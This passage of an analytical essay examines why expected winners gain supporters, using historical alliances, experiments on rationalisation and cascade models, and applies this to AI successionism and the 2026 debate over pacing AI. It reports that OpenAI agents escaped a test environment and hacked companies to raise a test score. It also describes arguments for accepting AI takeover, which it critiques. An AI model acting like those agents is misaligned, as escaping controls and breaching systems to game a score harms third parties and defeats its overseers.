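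People also used the slogan about domestic politics. Konoe was planning a single national movement on roughly European lines, and that summer the political parties dissolved themselves one after another to avoid being left out. Politicians partly admired a system that seemed to work, but they also risked losing influence if they stayed outside the new movement.

Japan had specific aims in allying with Germany, which makes it a weaker example of what Schweller calls wave-of-the-future bandwagoning than it first appears. It wanted the oil of the Dutch East Indies and an end to the supply route to China through Indochina. Officials also worried that a victorious Germany would claim the French and Dutch colonies for itself, so they saw an early agreement as a way to keep Germany out of Asia. Matsuoka hoped the pact would frighten the United States into staying neutral. The German victories increased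 Japan's potential gains and strengthened a faction that had wanted the alliance all along.

The pact's terms were cautious too. Each country promised to help if one of the others was attacked by a power not yet in the European war or the war in China, which in practice meant the United States. The pact did not require Japan to fight Britain, and Japan did not attack until December 1941, over fourteen months later, when the German army was already retreating from Moscow. The pact also failed as a deterrent. The United States stopped exports of scrap iron to Japan as the pact was being concluded, and Americans increasingly saw the two wars as one.

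### Waves of regimes and the fear of communism

Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) and the book *Aftershocks* (2017) that political systems spread in bursts after sudden changes in the balance between great powers. He identifies four such shocks. Democracy spread after the end of the First World War and the collapse of the Soviet Union, fascism gained from the Depression, and both democracy and communism spread after the end of the Second World War.

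Gunitsky thinks a shock works in three ways. The winners can impose their system by force. They can attract other countries with trade, aid and protection. And a sudden success or failure provides evidence about which system works better, so foreigners imitate the winner. These correspond fairly closely to fear, profit and changed beliefs, and only the last resembles a wave of the future. To test the theory, he measured each leading state's share of the great powers' military and industrial strength, and found that democracy, fascism and communism spread as the states that represented them grew stronger.

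The correlation doesn't show how much of a wave was imitation, and the share must have differed greatly between waves. After 1945 the Soviet army was decisive in Romania and Hungary. Germany had no troops in Brazil or Estonia in the 1930s, so dictatorships there are better evidence of imitation, provided that the dictators really were imitating Germany.

In *Assault on Democracy* (2021), Kurt Weyland of the University of Texas argues that fear of communism turned many people towards dictatorship. The Russian revolution of 1917 inspired communist risings in several countries. Almost all of them failed, and the Hungarian Soviet republic of 1919, one of the few to take power, lasted 133 days. But the example of Russia was so vivid that landowners, officers and much of the middle class greatly overestimated the danger, and they came to prefer a dictator to the risk of revolution. On this view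 communism, which claimed that its victory was inevitable, gained more opponents than supporters.

Nazis' own accounts lend some support to this. In 1934 the sociologist Theodore Abel held a prize competition for party members' essays on why they had joined. Bosshart and colleagues coded 580 of the essays and found that 49 per cent gave anti-communism as a cause, compared with 63 per cent for national renewal, 53 per cent for a sense of belonging, 29 per cent for economic hardship and 26 per cent for antisemitism. Most of the essayists were early and committed members, and they wrote for an audience after their party had won. Still, about half of them presented their decision as partly a response to the threat from another movement.

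Weyland adds that conservatives were often afraid of fascists as well, because a fascist mass movement would push the old elites aside. Many therefore set up dictatorships that suppressed both fascists and the left. In Austria, Engelbert Dollfuss banned the Nazi party in 1933 and crushed the socialists the following year. Konstantin Päts took emergency powers in Estonia in March 1934 because a right-wing veterans' movement looked likely to win the coming elections. Getúlio Vargas closed the Brazilian congress in 1937 on the pretext of a communist plot, and soon afterwards banned the Integralists, the country's fascists, who had expected to share power with him.

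The dates support Weyland's account for the 1920s. Hungary, Italy, Spain, Poland, Portugal and Lithuania all came under authoritarian rule before 1930, when Germany was still a democracy and the Depression had hardly begun. Gunitsky's account fits the 1930s better, when dictators from Lisbon to Bucharest borrowed uniforms, youth movements and single parties from Italy and Germany. The weakness of Weyland's account is that fear of communism was also a convenient excuse. Officers and landowners had other reasons to dislike elections, including land reform and their own loss of influence, and the communist plot Vargas cited was a forgery. One would need private letters and records, rather than public speeches, to know how frightened these people were.

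Both theories can be partly right, because a ruler may copy or even ally with a rising power while fighting its admirers at home. Ion Antonescu, the dictator of Romania, signed the Tripartite Pact in November 1940, when Germany dominated the continent and he wanted its help to recover territory from the Soviet Union. Two months later his army put down a revolt by the fascist Iron Guard. Hitler supported Antonescu because he needed Romanian oil and an orderly ally more than he needed the Guard.

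## Why an expected winner gains supporters: experiments and models

Polls and membership files can't show whether a forecast of victory changed what people wanted, because people who expect a result usually also want it. An experimenter can test this by randomly giving similar people different forecasts and asking how much they would like the result.

### Whether people come to like what they expect

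Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, did this in the week before the American presidential election of November 2000, between George W. Bush and Al Gore. They approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, in a shopping mall and on the Stanford campus. Each person read one of five made-up forecasts, attributed to fictitious experts who had supposedly called the last four elections to within one percentage point. The forecasts ranged from Gore winning by 51 to 43 per cent to Bush winning by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

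Republicans rated each candidate as more desirable the more likely he seemed to win. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell. They also rated Bush slightly higher as his chances rose, though this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07, where the usual threshold is 0.05). The 88 people who supported neither party showed no reliable change.

The effect was small. Kay and colleagues' test statistics imply that the forecast accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings of Bush and 6 per cent for Gore, after allowing for the other factors, whereas party accounted for about 40 per cent. These figures are rough, partly because some of the printed statistics cannot be right. For example, the one given for Democrats' ratings of Bush implies a p-value far below 0.001, but the paper reports 0.07.

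The lack of change among nonpartisans counts against the idea that an expected victory wins over the uncommitted, because they had no loyalty to hold them back. Kay and colleagues think people reconcile themselves only to outcomes they care about. If so, a forecast mostly helps people who already have something at stake accept the outcome, and does little to recruit the indifferent.

A forecast of votes also shows what other voters think, so people may simply have been following the majority. To rule this out, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. Students disliked a very large increase less when it seemed more likely, and liked a very large cut less when it seemed less likely. The likelihood of small changes made no difference. But whether fees would rise or fall accounted for about 60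 per cent of the variation in the students' ratings, while the extra influence of likelihood on large changes accounted for only about 6 per cent.

The forecasts were not very convincing. Among 183 other students who read them, those told the change was 80 per cent likely rated its likelihood at 6.0 on a nine-point scale, and those told it was 20 per cent likely rated it at 4.3. A more persuasive forecast might have had a larger effect. In the notation used earlier, the experiments suggest that raising *p*, the chance of victory, can slightly raise *C*, the value people place on the movement's aims. This supports a much weaker version of Orwell's idea that expecting a side to win can make people like it.

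### When a forecast provokes defiance

Psychologists have also found the opposite reaction, called reactance, in which people value a freedom more when somebody tries to take it away. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suspected that which reaction people had depended on whether they thought the restriction was certain. They told 76 undergraduates that experts believed lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some read nothing else. Others read that the government had decided to lower the limits and the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

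Students who thought the law was certain liked it more than students who read only the experts' view did, and those who thought it was merely likely liked it less. The standardised effects were 0.26 and −0.18, where zero means no difference, and the second narrowly missed statistical significance. Among students who often drove in the city, the effects were 0.41 and −0.40. Students who rarely drove there showed neither reaction.

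In a second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, in either the United States or India. When the ban was certain, those who read about the American ban cared less about using a phone at the wheel than those who read about the Indian one. When the ban was only likely, they cared more than the group reading about India, whether the chance that officials would reject it was "quite small" or "reasonable".

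If this holds for politics, a movement has a good reason to call its victory inevitable rather than very probable, because even a small doubt may make opponents more determined. The American polls of 1940 would also fit this pattern, since support for conscription rose as a German victory became likely but not certain. But Americans had practical reasons to arm that summer, so the polls don't show that reactance played a part.

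These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. A fee increase with an 80 per cent chance was not certain, so by the later rule the students should have resented it more than if they had heard nothing. They may have, but Kay and colleagues could not tell because every group heard a forecast. Still, the students disliked it less than an increase with a 20 per cent chance, whereas different degrees of uncertainty made no difference to attitudes about phones. Perhaps people react differently to paying more than to losing a freedom. The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each for the speed limits and 32 for the phone ban, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

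Certainty is not always enough to make people accept something. Laurin and colleagues doubt that Americans would accept a law under which the state arranged all marriages. In *Information about the US racial demographic shift triggers concerns about anti-White discrimination*, researchers told some of 176 white participants that white people would become a minority in the United States. Those participants supported conservative positions more than participants who had read about geographic mobility. The effect was small, and it did not appear among participants who also read that white Americans would keep their high status. The participants could not stop the demographic change, but they could support policies they thought would protect them from its consequences. Their response resembles balancing more than bandwagoning, and it depended on feeling threatened.

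Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people viewed a restrictive policy favourably when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. This suggests that a busy or exhausted person may accept a new rule that they would resist if they had time to think about it.

### The day a change takes effect

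Kristin Laurin later studied what happens when an expected change becomes real. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, meaning that she recorded her plan beforehand. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the samples. Laurin surveyed 29 San Franciscans the day before a ban on plastic water bottles took effect in 2014, and 50 the following week. The second group viewed the ban more favourably. In Ontario, she surveyed 127 smokers two days before a 2015 ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and 121 others two days after it. The later group recalled having smoked less in those places, which would have made the ban easier to bear.

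She also asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump at three points: in early December 2016, just before his inauguration in January, and in the three days after it. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more positive about him as more negative. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, the same pattern appeared among people who had preferred another candidate and among people who thought he performed badly at the ceremony.

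The timing matters because everyone had known since November that Trump would be president. If certainty alone had been enough, people should have adjusted before the inauguration, and some probably did. The further change afterwards suggests that living with a change affects people more than expecting it does. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, Laurin suggests that as a change becomes more real, people feel less able to alter it and more able to alter their own response. However, ordinary goodwill towards a new president may explain part of the result, and three days is a short time. The surveys of San Franciscans and Ontarians compared different people before and after, so they are weaker evidence that individuals changed their minds.

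Cognitive dissonance theory, one of the theories behind this research, holds that people adjust their attitudes to reduce the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against them. It predicts that people who freely agree to write an essay against their own opinion will move towards the essay's position more than people who had no choice. A replication of this classic test led by Vaidis (2024), with nearly 5,000 participants in 39 laboratories, did not find this difference. Sleegers (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, agrees with critics that the failure doesn't disprove the theory, since the team tested only one procedure. The failure also doesn't directly refute the experiments on forecasts, because their participants didn't choose to write anything.

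Kay and colleagues also relied on system justification theory, the idea that people want to see the social arrangements they live under as legitimate. If people treat politics as part of those arrangements, Americans who defend the existing system should also be more satisfied with their political institutions and more attached to democratic principles. *System justification and democracy* reports two studies that did not find this consistently. The experiments on forecasts also come largely from one circle of researchers, and most used small samples. A large replication by outside researchers would make the findings more convincing.

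### Voters who already knew the result

For many years, some French citizens knew who had won a presidential election before they voted. Guadeloupe, Martinique, French Guiana, Saint Pierre and Miquelon, and French Polynesia voted on the same Sunday as the mainland, but hours later. At 8 p.m. mainland time, French television announced projections that were usually within a fraction of a percentage point of the final result. These territories had only about 1.5 per cent of the electorate, so their votes could almost never change the outcome. A reform that took effect in 2005 moved their vote to Saturday.

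Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared elections before and after the reform. Between 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose from 46 to 65 per cent in the western territories and from 55 to 64 per cent in the eastern overseas territories, which had always voted before the mainland result was known. The rise was about 10 points larger in the west. After adjustments, they estimate that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 points, though estimates from other versions of their calculation range from 6 to 18. They found no clear change in parliamentary elections, in which each territory chose its own representatives and the mainland result did not decide the local race.

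The most reliable finding is thus that people stayed home when the result was already settled, rather than joining the winner. His opponents may have given up because their votes could no longer matter, and staying home is closer to non-resistance than to joining him.

Morton and colleagues also looked for bandwagon voting by comparing the winner's lead on the mainland with the same candidate's lead in the western territories, using 60 results. Before the reform, each extra point of mainland lead was associated with a lead about 1.2 points larger in the west. After the reform, each extra point was associated with a western lead about 4 points smaller. They conclude that voters had been following the announced winner.

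This part of the study is much less convincing because it covers only two elections after the reform. Nicolas Sarkozy won the 2007 run-off by about 6 points, and François Hollande won the 2012 run-off by about 3. Hollande was far more popular than Sarkozy in Guadeloupe and Martinique, so the smaller mainland lead happened to coincide with much larger leads there. Morton and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether voters switched to the winner or the winner's supporters were more willing to turn out.

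Brazil's 2018 presidential election helps separate these explanations. Faulty fingerprint checks delayed voting, and about a thousand voting machines were still in use when officials began to announce the run-off results. Jair Bolsonaro, who was leading, gained an estimated 12 points on those machines, and his opponent lost about as many. Nobody can vote tactically in a two-candidate race, so some people apparently switched sides because they knew who was ahead.

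The ballot was secret and the winner could not reward or punish anyone for their vote, so this is better evidence than any party's membership that an expected victory can attract people by itself. But it doesn't show why. Some voters may have enjoyed being on the winning side (*V*), and others may have thought that so many people were unlikely to be wrong.

### From elections and speed limits to dictatorships

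Kay and colleagues thought that all political systems, even autocratic ones, probably benefit when people rationalise what they expect. Laurin and colleagues, writing during the Arab uprisings, suggested that citizens accept a regime while it seems permanent and become defiant once they see similar regimes fall. Both suggestions are plausible, but experiments about speed limits and tuition fees are weak evidence for them.

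The most obvious difference is that the stakes are higher under a dictatorship. A losing party can try again at the next election, and a driver who can't use a phone has lost very little, but people under a dictatorship may lose their jobs, homes or lives. Higher stakes could strengthen rationalisation, since the experiments found it only where people cared about the outcome. They could also prevent it, because some changes are too abhorrent to accept. A Jewish family in Germany in 1938, for example, could hardly have thought better of the regime because it seemed permanent.

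Rating a politician a little more highly is also a much smaller step than joining his party, so the experiments are better evidence of accommodation than of active support. They cover days or weeks, while the writers in Poland who came to terms with communism took years to do so.

The general tendency to come to accept what seems unavoidable probably does transfer, because it requires neither an election nor an especially weak character. Rewards, punishment and censorship would all change the size of the effect, so the size does not transfer. People's public statements under a dictatorship are also a poor guide to what they think.

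### Joining early or waiting

Someone who expects a movement to win still has to decide when to join it. Let *p* again be the chance of victory. Let *E* be the reward for joining early, *L* the reward for joining after the victory, and *S* the penalty for having joined if the movement loses. (*L* stood for that penalty in the earlier formula.) Joining early is worth *pE* − (1 − *p*)*S* on average. Waiting is worth *pL*, because a person who waits loses nothing if the movement fails. Joining early therefore pays if

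*p*(*E* − *L*) > (1 − *p*)*S*.

Rearranged, *p* must be greater than *S* / (*E* − *L* + *S*). The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | *E* | *L* | *S* | Joining early pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latecomers receive a smaller reward | 10 | 4 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Latecomers receive nothing | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0.47 |
| The winners punish latecomers | 10 | −5 | 9 | 0.38 |
| The movement's opponents are too weak to punish much | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
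| Latecomers receive the same reward | 10 | 10 | 9 | Never |

The last row matters most for inevitability claims. If *E* equals *L*, even a person who is certain of victory has no reason to join early. A forecast creates urgency only if latecomers will do worse, so a movement that wants recruits has to promise something to early joiners or threaten those who wait. The Nazi party did this, perhaps without intending to, when it announced in April 1933 that it would stop accepting new members.

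In the formula, the decision to join also depends on the penalty opponents could impose after defeating the movement. Cautious people will wait if that penalty is heavy. When opponents look unable or unwilling to punish anyone, people risk little by joining, even if victory is fairly unlikely, as in the fourth row.

Rewards may also shrink as more people claim them, because the number of ministries and villas is limited and joining early earns no distinction if everyone does it. Someone who can postpone the choice for a few weeks may learn a good deal by waiting. Both favour waiting more than the formula suggests. Conviction favours joining, because a believer gains something from it whatever the odds.

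### How one person can stop a cascade

Most people have no independent way to estimate *p*, so they look at how many others have joined. Suppose a man takes the share of his neighbours who belong to a movement as its chance of winning. If he needs *p* to exceed 0.6, he will join once more than 60 per cent of them have.

The American sociologist Mark Granovetter made such tipping points the basis of a general theory. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before he does, because at that point the advantages of acting begin to outweigh the disadvantages for him. His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One has a threshold of 0, one of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without anyone else acting first. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins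 him, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join a single rioter, and the riot would end there. The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51, but a reporter would probably describe the first as a violent mob and the second as peaceful citizens with a vandal among them. Granovetter (1978) concluded in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* that counting preferences is not enough to predict what a group will do.

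A movement's growth is an unreliable guide to people's beliefs. If far more people joined a party in one town than in a similar one, the cause may be a few early members rather than greater enthusiasm across the town. One respected person who refuses to join may also hold back many others, although nobody could know this in advance.

The example is deliberately fragile, because changing one person with a threshold of 1 would make no difference if several people had that threshold. Real people also pay more attention to their friends and colleagues than to the total number who have joined, and they care who those people are as well as how many there are. Thresholds are nearly impossible to measure beforehand, so the model is more useful for explaining why cascades are hard to predict than for predicting them.

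It also assumes that people can see what others are doing. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois describe a problem by the political scientist Michael Chwe in which four people would each revolt if at least three took part, and each knows only the thresholds of the people they are linked to. If the four are linked in a square, each person knows that two others are willing, but not whether those two know enough to count on a third, so all four stay at home. If three of them are all linked to one another, each knows that the other two are willing and that they know the same about everyone in the group, so these three revolt. The number of willing people is the same in both cases, which helps to explain why a ruler might worry more about a public meeting than about widespread private discontent.

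### Opinions that people hide

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran added the idea of preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's wishes because of social or political pressure. In his account, people weigh the discomfort of lying against the penalties for speaking openly. Those penalties shrink as more people speak, so each person has a point at which they will stop pretending.

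When a movement is gaining power, its sympathisers speak up and its opponents fall silent, so its apparent support grows faster than its real support. People who judge the movement's chances by what others say then overestimate its chances, which persuades more people to go along with it. Everyone may end up going along because they expect the movement to win, even if few of them want it to.

The same process can also make a regime lose support. Private discontent may build up for years while everyone goes on applauding, because nobody has yet reached the point of speaking out. Granovetter's second crowd could have only one open dissident for a long time, until one other person becomes slightly bolder and soon the whole crowd is protesting. Counting open dissidents the day before would have made the regime seem safe.

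Kuran's main historical example was eastern Europe in 1989. In Leipzig, the weekly demonstrations grew from several thousand people in late September to about 70,000 on 9 October and some 300,000 two weeks later. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, in which 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and only 5 per cent said they had expected it. Yet afterwards many writers found it easy to list reasons why the regime had been bound to fall.

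The crowds grew partly because of hidden opinion and partly because protesting became less dangerous. Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the East German government, and the security forces in Leipzig did not shoot. People therefore had a new reason to come out even if their opinions and willingness to take risks had not changed.

Kuran's theory is also hard to test, because researchers usually learn about people's hidden opinions only after a regime falls. By then, as Kuran pointed out, people have a motive to exaggerate their earlier opposition. In Germany, some support for the Nazis had been pretence, but after the war some people also hid support they still felt. Almost nobody publicly defended the Nazis after 1945, yet in American surveys of the occupied population in 1945 and 1946, about half the respondents said that National Socialism had been a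 good idea badly carried out.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

If people join a movement because they expect it to win, and it wins because they joined, their expectation helped cause the result. French elections are a mild example. *Voters Often Opt for Candidate They Expect to Win* (Gill, 2020), a summary of research on thousands of these elections, reports that some voters favour whoever led in the preliminary round because they want to back the eventual winner, and that this often changes the outcome.

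If enough people expect a movement to win, that expectation can make it win. In an invented example, a movement needs the support of more than half of a country's officials to take power. Thirty per cent will support it and 30 per cent will oppose it whatever happens, while the other 40 per cent will side with whoever they expect to win. The movement gets 70 per cent and takes power if this last group expects it to win, but gets only 30 per cent and fails if they expect it to lose.

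Either forecast would come true if the officials in the middle believed it, so neither result was inevitable. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on similar models in the 1970s, found that such a group can settle at more than one stable level of participation. Someone who had predicted victory could point to the result as proof, even though the opposite prediction might have come true just as easily.

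Plekhanov counted the encouraging effect of the forecast among the causes of a revolution, and in a case like this he was right. But the same reasoning gives opponents a reason to dispute the forecast in public, even if they can't say who will win. They need only persuade enough people in the middle that the outcome is still open, and that others think so too.

Belief can't bring about every outcome. If 55 per cent of officials supported the movement unconditionally, it would win even if everyone else expected it to fail. If only 5 per cent did, and the same 40 per cent joined because they expected it to win, it would reach 45 per cent and fall short.

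## Whether belief in AI's inevitability could recruit supporters for a misaligned AI

People who call AI inevitable may be making any of three claims: that nobody can stop companies and governments from building more powerful AI, that AI systems will come to hold power over people, or that opposing this is useless or wrong. Each claim needs different evidence. Nobody stopped the spread of cars, for example, but cars don't hold power over people. And someone sure that AI would rule might still think it worth resisting for as long as possible, as Popper said of a brutal regime. Only the third claim is about how people should respond, so it matters most to whether they would side with a misaligned AI.

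### Sutton and the other successionists

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that "succession" to AI, or to human beings augmented with AI, is inevitable. His argument had four steps: no government or organisation gives humanity an agreed view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

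The argument is less certain than its conclusion suggests. Someone who gave each step a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all four at 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. The lack of a world government doesn't rule out agreement, since countries with very different aims phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The step from intelligence to power is the hardest to judge. Humans came to dominate less intelligent animals, but the most intelligent people seldom rule the others. Sutton also gave no date and included augmented humans, so his forecast covers some futures in which people still run things with the help of machines.

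AI successionism is the view that AI will replace humanity as the leading intelligence and that people should accept or welcome this. Sutton, who welcomes it, told Patel that the universe had gone from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and was now producing designed beings, and that people should be proud of their part in this. In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, he wrote that one can see AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step", and that in that case people should embrace it. Like Lindbergh's appeal to living matter, this argument gives inevitability as a reason for support without showing that the outcome would be good.

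Patel accepted all four steps and still objected. He said that a Russian in the 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was governing badly, but should have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. Sutton replied that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary. This makes him much less fatalistic than his abstract suggests, though a change can hardly be voluntary if it will happen whatever people choose. He also said that the present state of the world was "pretty bad", which made him open to change, so he has a reason besides the forecast, as the Webbs did.

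Some successionists hardly rely on AI's inevitability. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015. That charge of prejudice would have the same force if AI were easy to stop. The writer Daniel Faggella thinks AI should eventually take over if it is a "worthy successor", but he wants governments to restrain the AI race until people know what would make it worthy.

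The effective accelerationists, a loose online movement that began in 2022, come closer to holding all three claims. According to their founding notes, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to write under a pseudonym, thermodynamics favours ever more intelligent civilisations that use ever more energy. Nobody can stop this acceleration, according to the notes, so people might as well embrace it. But the laws of thermodynamics don't determine which machines a country will build in the next ten years, just as they didn't determine who would win at Stalingrad. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who sympathises with the movement and invests in AI companies, argued differently in a 2023 manifesto. He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and that this was a form of murder. If he is right, opposing AI is wrong because of what AI can do, not because AI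 is inevitable, and opposition is most wrong where it is most likely to succeed.

### Resignation inside the AI companies

Some people in the AI industry expect AI to take over but don't welcome it. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that people in the industry share this view because they feel "that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He urged his audience to reject this view.

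Ball explained how it might happen in the published version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which he presented as his own opinion, not the company's. He imagined a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and run the factories better than people can. If human managers only slow the business down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop managing. Their competitors must then do the same or lose customers. Eventually people give up control of the economy, although no machine has seized anything and perhaps nobody wanted the result. Every step is accommodation, and the argument resembles Burnham's claim that war would force every country to adopt the managerial economy. It has a similar weakness, because governments decide which kinds of competition to allow.

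Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reported a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big companies. He expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule over everyone. He would have preferred a different outcome, but could see no other once superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived, "which we cannot stop at this point". He is resigned to this outcome, yet his work brings it closer. The dispute between Miłosz and Herling over the Polish writers applies to him almost unchanged. His belief may be why he does the work, or it may make the work, which is presumably well paid, easier to live with.

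In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued that thinking about AI's progress and its dangers together is painful, and that ideas which relieve the pain will spread. An ideology can do this by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. His theory fits the finding by Kay and colleagues that people reconcile themselves only to outcomes they care about. But Kulveit did not test the theory, and it doesn't show that successionists are wrong, because a comforting belief can be true.

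Critics of inevitability deny the forecast itself. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He thinks technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and regulation can change that direction by rewarding some uses and punishing others. If so, the belief that nobody can control AI helps make itself true, because engineers and officials who hold it won't try. The undecided officials in the earlier example are in the same position, since they could bring about either result by expecting it.

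### What the public says

Outside the industry, fewer people seem ready to give way. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and about one in ten were more excited than concerned. Nearly six in ten said they had little or no control over the use of AI in their lives, and about the same share wanted more, so feeling powerless had evidently not made most of them content. Pew asked about people's own lives, so the answers don't show whether they thought society could change AI's course.

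Pew also asked what part AI should play in various activities. Large majorities accepted it for forecasting the weather and looking for financial crime, but about six in ten said it should play no part in deciding how to govern the country.

That autumn the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64 per cent gave one of two answers: that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists had shown it to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should develop it at all. Only 5 per cent wanted it as fast as possible. The institute campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, so it had an interest in the result. People could have given either of the first two answers whether or not they thought a ban would work.

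Answers vary greatly with the wording of the question and the country. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an algorithm. About half of the Europeans were in favour, but more than two-thirds of the British were against. People could say yes because they disliked politicians, without believing that AI was bound to rule. The survey does suggest that an AI could gain support by being less unpopular than the people in charge, as several dictators did at first.

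### The dispute over pace in 2026

During 2026, many of the people who build AI began to treat the speed of its development as a choice. The immediate cause was an accident that OpenAI revealed in July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company's agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development.

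On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They wanted a way to slow development because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but as The Decoder pointed out, they did not ask for a pause.

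This pressure differs from inevitability, as a small example shows. Suppose that two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. Now suppose that a law fines any company that races 2 units. If the other company slows down, racing now yields 2 and slowing down yields 3. If the other races, racing yields −1 and slowing down yields 0. Both companies therefore slow down, even though either could have sincerely called the race unstoppable before the law.

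In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might take over much of the internet's infrastructure. He proposed first placing outside evaluators in each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had already asked the companies to agree on a common framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

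President Trump refused the proposal. He sees AI as a contest with China and wants little regulation, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that China also dismissed the proposal, as a "Cold War playbook". These refusals are a serious obstacle to slowing AI, but they are decisions that the same governments or their successors could reverse. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January.

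The fear that China would overtake the US if American companies slowed down may also be too strong. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind the American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A follower that depends on copying has less to copy when the leader slows down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same point to argue for American rules that don't wait for a treaty. The estimates are rough, and China could respond by doing more research of its own, but they are a reason to investigate the claim "if we stop, they win" rather than assume it.

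On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Hours later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence and declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

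Six weeks at one company is a short delay, and Karpf notes that Amodei was asking for a slower race while winning it. Amodei still calls stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The events of 2026 show that companies can choose to change the speed of AI development. Nobody has yet tried to stop it, so the claim that it can't be stopped is untested.

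### The forecast and the missing winner

Burnham's failed predictions don't show that forecasts about AI are wrong. He extrapolated from a year or so of German victories, which Germany's enemies could reverse. AI researchers can give the same tasks to successive models and measure the improvement over several years. Some figures come from interested parties. When Anthropic sold shares in November, it stated that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. But outsiders can check and repeat many measurements of AI progress, which nobody could do with Burnham's impression that Germany was a young society.

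These measurements are evidence about what AI can do, but much weaker evidence about who will hold power. That depends on which decisions people give to machines, how well they guard their computers, and what their governments forbid. Anyone forecasting AI rule, like anyone forecasting victory in 1940, has to predict how the other side will respond. A reader can accept that AI will soon write nearly all software and still reject Sutton's conclusion.

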